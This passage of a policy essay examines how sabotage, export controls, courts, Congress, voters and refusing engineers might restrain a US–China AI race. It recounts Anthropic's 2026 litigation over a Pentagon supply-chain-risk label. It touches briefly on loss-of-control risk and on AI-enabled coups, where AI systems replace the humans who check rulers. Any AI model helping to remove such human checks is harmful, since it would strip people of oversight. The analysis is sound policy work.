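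Neither kind of pressure does much to prevent carelessness. American and Chinese developers might both skip safety tests to keep up with each other, without either pulling ahead. Each government would then have reason to fear an accident in the other's laboratories, since a loss of control would threaten both. But outsiders can see a data centre more easily than a missing test, and a government that tolerates the same shortcuts at home is badly placed to complain. Sabotage also can't make a developer repeat a test, as a regulator can. It can only damage equipment, and developers who have lost a month to repairs may skip more tests to make up for it.

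Mutual sabotage could still leave more time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China would attack and delay American development by at least six months at 60 per cent. He gives a further 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

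These are one analyst's guesses. In Gan's model, six more months would cut the remaining hazard by about 40 per cent if developers used them for safety work. Under threat of attack, developers might instead spend much of that time dispersing chips and hiding their work, and secrecy would make it harder for anyone else to find their mistakes. The risk of nuclear war could also outweigh the benefit of any delay.

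Export controls slow only one side, which gives the leader a margin it could use to slow down without falling behind. The US government has not yet asked its companies to use the margin this way, so the controls have mainly lengthened the US lead. They may also have made Chinese leaders more determined to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and warns the United States against provoking it.

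Some RAND researchers would stop trying to slow a rival. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each stays competitive and protects itself against harm from AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first and does not try to restrict the pace of AI. Both plans would probably lower the risk of war, but they would also give up sabotage as a possible way to slow development, which makes them a poor choice for anyone who thinks developers need more time.

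Hendrycks and Khoja hope to keep the threat of sabotage as a restraint but make it safer by tying it to an agreement. In their view, cautious rivals would accept a halt only if they could detect and stop violations, and the prospect of sabotage gives them a reason to allow inspections. The threat would then apply to limits that both sides had accepted, as in MIRI's draft treaty. A competitor would still decide whether to attack, and only its own courts, legislators and voters could restrain it.

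## Courts, legislatures, voters and companies as restraints on a government

A president who orders a faster AI programme, or an attack on a rival country's, needs other people to pay for it and carry it out. Judges can rule the order unlawful, legislators can refuse to fund it, engineers can resign, and voters can choose another president. These people have no power over the rival country, and they usually have no force to use against their own government.

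### Why governments obey law that nobody can enforce on them

The US Supreme Court has no army and depends on Congress for its budget, yet presidents obey most of its rulings, including ones they hate. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson 2009) treats this as the same puzzle as why states comply with treaties. Constitutional law, like international law, has no power above the state to enforce it. Courts are part of the government they are supposed to restrain, and they lack the means to coerce the rest of it.

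James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, feared that written limits on government would be mere "parchment barriers". He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and hoped the limits would hold if power were divided among officials who would each defend their own share.

Goldsmith and Levinson give other reasons why governments comply. A party in power may tolerate its opponents' speech and protect independent judges because it expects to be in opposition one day. The same kind of reciprocity keeps treaties going. Politicians may keep a rule they dislike because a fight over it could unsettle other rules they rely on. A court ruling helps scattered groups react together, because they all learn from it that the government has broken a rule. Over time, officials and citizens may come to believe in the rules.

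But some compliance needs no special explanation, because many constitutional rules forbid things that powerful politicians did not much want to do anyway. The Supreme Court, for example, has seldom opposed a settled national majority for long. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same doubt about compliance with treaties. This doubt suggests that domestic checks on an AI race will work best when a powerful group at home opposes racing. If both main American parties wanted above all to beat China, ambitious politicians would compete to speed up the AI programme.

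Levinson (2024) extends the comparison in *Law for Leviathan*, a book about how law can govern the state as well as come from it. According to *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the book, Levinson is arguing against Hobbes's view that the state is the only source of law and so cannot be subject to it. If Levinson is right, a state may be restrained even without an enforcer, so premise 5 needs better support than anarchy alone.

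Goldsmith and Levinson also contrast international and constitutional law with the ordinary law that binds companies, which police can enforce. This contrast fits the claim that states are harder to restrain than firms, so it gives premise 5 some support. They take no position on how well constitutional law works, but they expect cooperation to be harder between countries than within one, because countries differ more in their interests and values.

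### What a court can stop

The best-known American test of whether courts can restrain a president came during the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, because a strike was about to stop production and the armed forces needed steel. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He returned the mills the same day, and the workers then went on strike for seven weeks.

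Justice Robert Jackson wrote the opinion that lawyers now cite most. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

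Truman obeyed the court even though it could not have forced him to, but the case also fits the more sceptical part of Goldsmith and Levinson's account. He was very unpopular by 1952, and the judges sided with Congress against him. They might have found it harder to stop a popular president with a supportive Congress.

A president who seized an AI company without permission from Congress would face the same objection as Truman. If Congress had approved a state programme, Jackson's reasoning would strengthen the president's legal position. American federal courts also hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury of their own. The steel companies could sue because they had lost control of their mills, but a government laboratory that skips safety tests may endanger everyone without yet injuring anyone in particular. Judges are therefore better placed to stop a government from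 taking over AI companies than to slow a programme it already owns.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI company refused a demand from the American military and sued the government over what followed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. The company's terms for the military always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two red lines.

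Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called these concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. WFMD quotes his spokesman as saying that the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides are taken at their word, they disagreed more about who could rule out a military use of AI than about which uses were acceptable.

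Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree, and threatened to designate the company a *supply-chain risk* if it didn't. Congress created that label to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

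#### When the designation took effect

Sources date the designation differently because Hegseth made it in stages. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March, the date given in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives as the date of formal notice.

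#### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws to blacklist Anthropic, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One law covers contracts for military information systems, while the other could extend the ban to civilian agencies after a review, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation under the first, narrower law in California, where Lin blocked it on 26 March until she could decide the case. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

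On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's deputies. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael told Amodei in an email about their draft contract that "we are very close here". Lin found the email inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

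The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot enter, change or switch off a model after delivering it, while Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the Washington majority, considered what the company does before delivery. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. He did not doubt the company's good intentions, but he held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

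Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings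 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request is publicly known. Meanwhile the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still use it.

#### What a refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal did not stop any military use of AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. A complete victory in court would protect Anthropic's right to refuse and to criticise the government, but nobody in either case asked a judge to slow military AI.

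That right would matter more if other companies used it too, and some evidently saw their own interests at stake. TechNet and other technology associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. Goldsmith and Levinson would expect something close to this, since a company may defend a competitor's rights in case it needs them next.

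The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that sets its own red lines can also drop them. Congress could settle the matter by legislating limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

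### Money and inquiries

Congress has stopped a dangerous state programme before. In 1992 it attached a nine-month halt in nuclear testing to an energy and water spending bill. President George H. W. Bush disliked the halt, but the bill also paid for a giant particle collider in Texas, and he signed it a month before an election. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the halt, and the United States carried out no explosive nuclear test for more than thirty years.

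The halt lasted partly because the United States lost little by it. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, Russia had already stopped testing, and the United States had data from more than a thousand tests of its own. Even so, Congress had restrained the government's own weapons programme against the president's wishes, which no foreign body could have done.

Congress has done much less about military AI. In defence acts passed between 2023 and 2025, it required the Pentagon to report changes to its policy on autonomous weapons and list the ones it approves. It also declared that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons, and told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Legislators may learn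 more about what the military is doing through these measures, but none of the measures limits how quickly it develops AI or how capable its models become.

Inquiries help only if legislators want to use what they learn, and officials may decline to answer, as Kessler did on one point at the July hearing on the Fable 5 shutdown. Legislatures have more power through their control of spending. A frontier programme needs so many data centres and so much electricity that a government would struggle to hide the spending in its budget, and Congress could make each year's funds depend on an independent safety review. Congress would have to set that condition before the programme had suppliers and jobs in many members' districts.

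### Whether voters want a slower race

Most Americans favour caution on AI in polls. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults later that year and found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. Both polls came before the AI attacks of July 2026, so support for caution may have grown since.

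Weakly held opinions may not change how people vote. Gallup also asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2025 hardly any named AI. Investors and executives still gave more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. These donors evidently think elections will shape AI policy, but their spending is not evidence that voters choose candidates based on the candidates' views on AI.

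The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s is a useful precedent because it also asked two rivals to stop a race. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That November, voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot. Two years later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many voters who favored a freeze must have cared more about other issues.

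The movement may still have influenced Reagan. In January 1984 he began speaking about the Soviet Union in a more conciliatory way, and in 1987 he signed the INF Treaty. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the protesters, to his own dislike of nuclear weapons, or to Gorbachev. Public opinion probably influenced leaders more by making an agreement attractive than by punishing them for not having one.

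### The price of breaking a public promise

Voters might also restrain a leader by punishing broken promises. The political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) set out the idea of *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down looks weak or incompetent, and voters may punish him. Because leaders know this, a public threat is more believable than a private one. Fearon suggested that democracies can make more credible threats than autocracies because democratic leaders are easier to remove.

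Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who fear them avoid making threats they won't carry out. Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) therefore used a survey experiment, in which 1,127 American adults read about an invented crisis where one country invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out from the start. Others read that he threatened to push the invaders back by force and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both versions, but 49 per cent disapproved of the president when he had made the empty threat, compared with 33 per cent when he had stayed out, an audience cost of 16 points.

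Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that this matters much outside a survey. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they found that leaders in real crises usually kept their threats vague so that they could back down without plainly breaking their word. They also argue that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent, and that autocratic opponents may not notice the domestic pressure on a democratic leader. Tomz told his participants exactly what the president had promised and done, but voters in a real crisis often do not know this.

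Autocrats can also face such costs. Jessica Weeks argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many of them answer to generals or party officials who can remove them. She found that most kinds of autocracy could signal their resolve about as well as democracies, except those in which one person controls the officials who might punish him. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and his colleagues' complaints included his handling of the Cuban missile crisis. It is hard to judge whether Xi Jinping faces similar pressure. China's ruling party has many powerful officials, but Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has purged potential rivals.

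#### Racing or falling behind

Most of this research concerns threats to use force, whereas an AI agreement would be a promise to hold back. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Jack Levy and three colleagues, examined both kinds of commitment. Participants judged a president who broke a promise to fight more harshly than one who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. If people think about AI in the same way, a leader who broke a promise to slow down would lose less support than one who let a rival advance after promising to stop it.

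Leaders have also gained by accusing opponents of letting the country fall behind. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. He won so narrowly that nobody can tell whether the claim decided the election, but it was plainly an attractive charge, and secrecy made it difficult for President Eisenhower's administration to refute.

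If the United States and China slowed down together, voters could have the caution they support without the loss they fear. A president could therefore offer China a mutual limit at little political risk, and might gain support. Slowing down alone would be much riskier for him, because he would be blamed if China got ahead but would get little credit for an accident that never happened. If he later broke a mutual limit, he would probably say that China had cheated first, and voters would have little way to check.

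### Engineers who refuse

Governments need skilled people for dangerous projects, and those people can object. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract. The staff's objection, like Anthropic's refusal, took only their own company out of the work, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.

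Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which the government ran itself, had even less influence. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and the project carried on without him. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it. Thousands of others kept working, most without knowing what they were building.

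Refusal has more effect if only a few hundred people can do the work and many refuse together. Frontier AI fits this description better than most technologies, because its leading researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. But AI itself may remove this restraint. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might disobey, and that AI systems could replace them. Similarly, if AI agents did most of a laboratory's research, a government could lose its most cautious engineers without losing much time, and fewer people would know enough to warn anyone outside.

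Developers could train AI agents to refuse certain tasks. But under the September ruling in Washington, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for building such refusals into its model, even if the supplier's motives are good. A government in a hurry could therefore legally prefer models that refuse less. To keep this restraint, legislators would need to require by law either some refusals or a minimum number of people with the power to stop a training run.

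### What secrecy takes away

To restrain a government, courts, legislatures, voters and companies need to know what it is doing. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a lawsuit against a secret electronic surveillance programme. It did so because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government was intercepting their own messages, so the programme's secrecy protected it from judicial review.

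In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about several programmes, including one that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The leak gave phone customers the evidence they needed to sue. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it the next month. Judges, legislators and voters could in principle have acted against the programme for years, but most of them did not know it existed.

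Two years passed between the leak and the new law, which could be too long in an AI race. Snowden also fled the country to avoid prosecution, which few employees would be willing to do. Many AI laws exempt defence and national security, which would make it even harder for outsiders to learn about a state AI programme. Secret briefings for a few members of Congress help, but members who learn of a danger this way cannot warn voters or explain why they want to cut the programme's funding.

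A judge or legislator deciding whether to stop a government's AI programme would need to know about its safety tests, the model's failures and officials' reasons for continuing. These are much easier to conceal than data centres and much of the spending, which outsiders might be able to see.

### Restraint on one side only

Domestic opponents can persuade a government to slow down, but they have no influence over its rival. In October 1949 scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb two months earlier, and Truman's other advisers warned that it might build a hydrogen bomb too. In January 1950 he ordered the work to go ahead. The scientists had good access to the government and strong arguments, but they could not promise that Soviet scientists would not build the bomb.

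Stronger domestic restraints could put democracies at a disadvantage in an AI race. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, China's legislature rarely opposes its leaders, and an engineer who publicly refused military work would risk much more than an American would. If American judges or voters slowed a programme while China's continued, the United States might fall behind because it is more open. People who want to race can use this fear to argue against every domestic check.

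Chinese leaders sometimes respond to public pressure. In late November 2022, people in many cities protested against strict Covid controls, and the government dropped most of the controls within two weeks. The protests were probably only part of the reason, because the virus was already spreading beyond the government's control. The protesters were also suffering from the policy every day, whereas few Chinese citizens would feel the effects of a hurried AI training run until something went wrong.

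The disadvantage is easy to exaggerate, because by late 2026 American courts and legislators had not slowed frontier development. Openness may also help a democracy make agreements. If Congress wrote a limit on training into law, Chinese officials could read the law, follow the debates about it, and notice if a president tried to repeal it. That would give them more reason to trust the limit than a promise one leader could quickly withdraw. A Chinese law would reassure American officials less, because the Communist Party can change or ignore it without public debate. They would therefore need stronger verification.

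Legislators can also make their country's restraint depend on what others do. In a 1992 law, Congress banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. China held its last test in July 1996, before the cutoff. Compliance with the condition could be checked because instruments around the world can detect the shock of an underground nuclear explosion. Congress could write a similar condition into a limit on AI training. But until inspectors can tell what a rival's chips are computing, nobody could disprove a claim that the condition had been met, made by a president who wanted to resume training.
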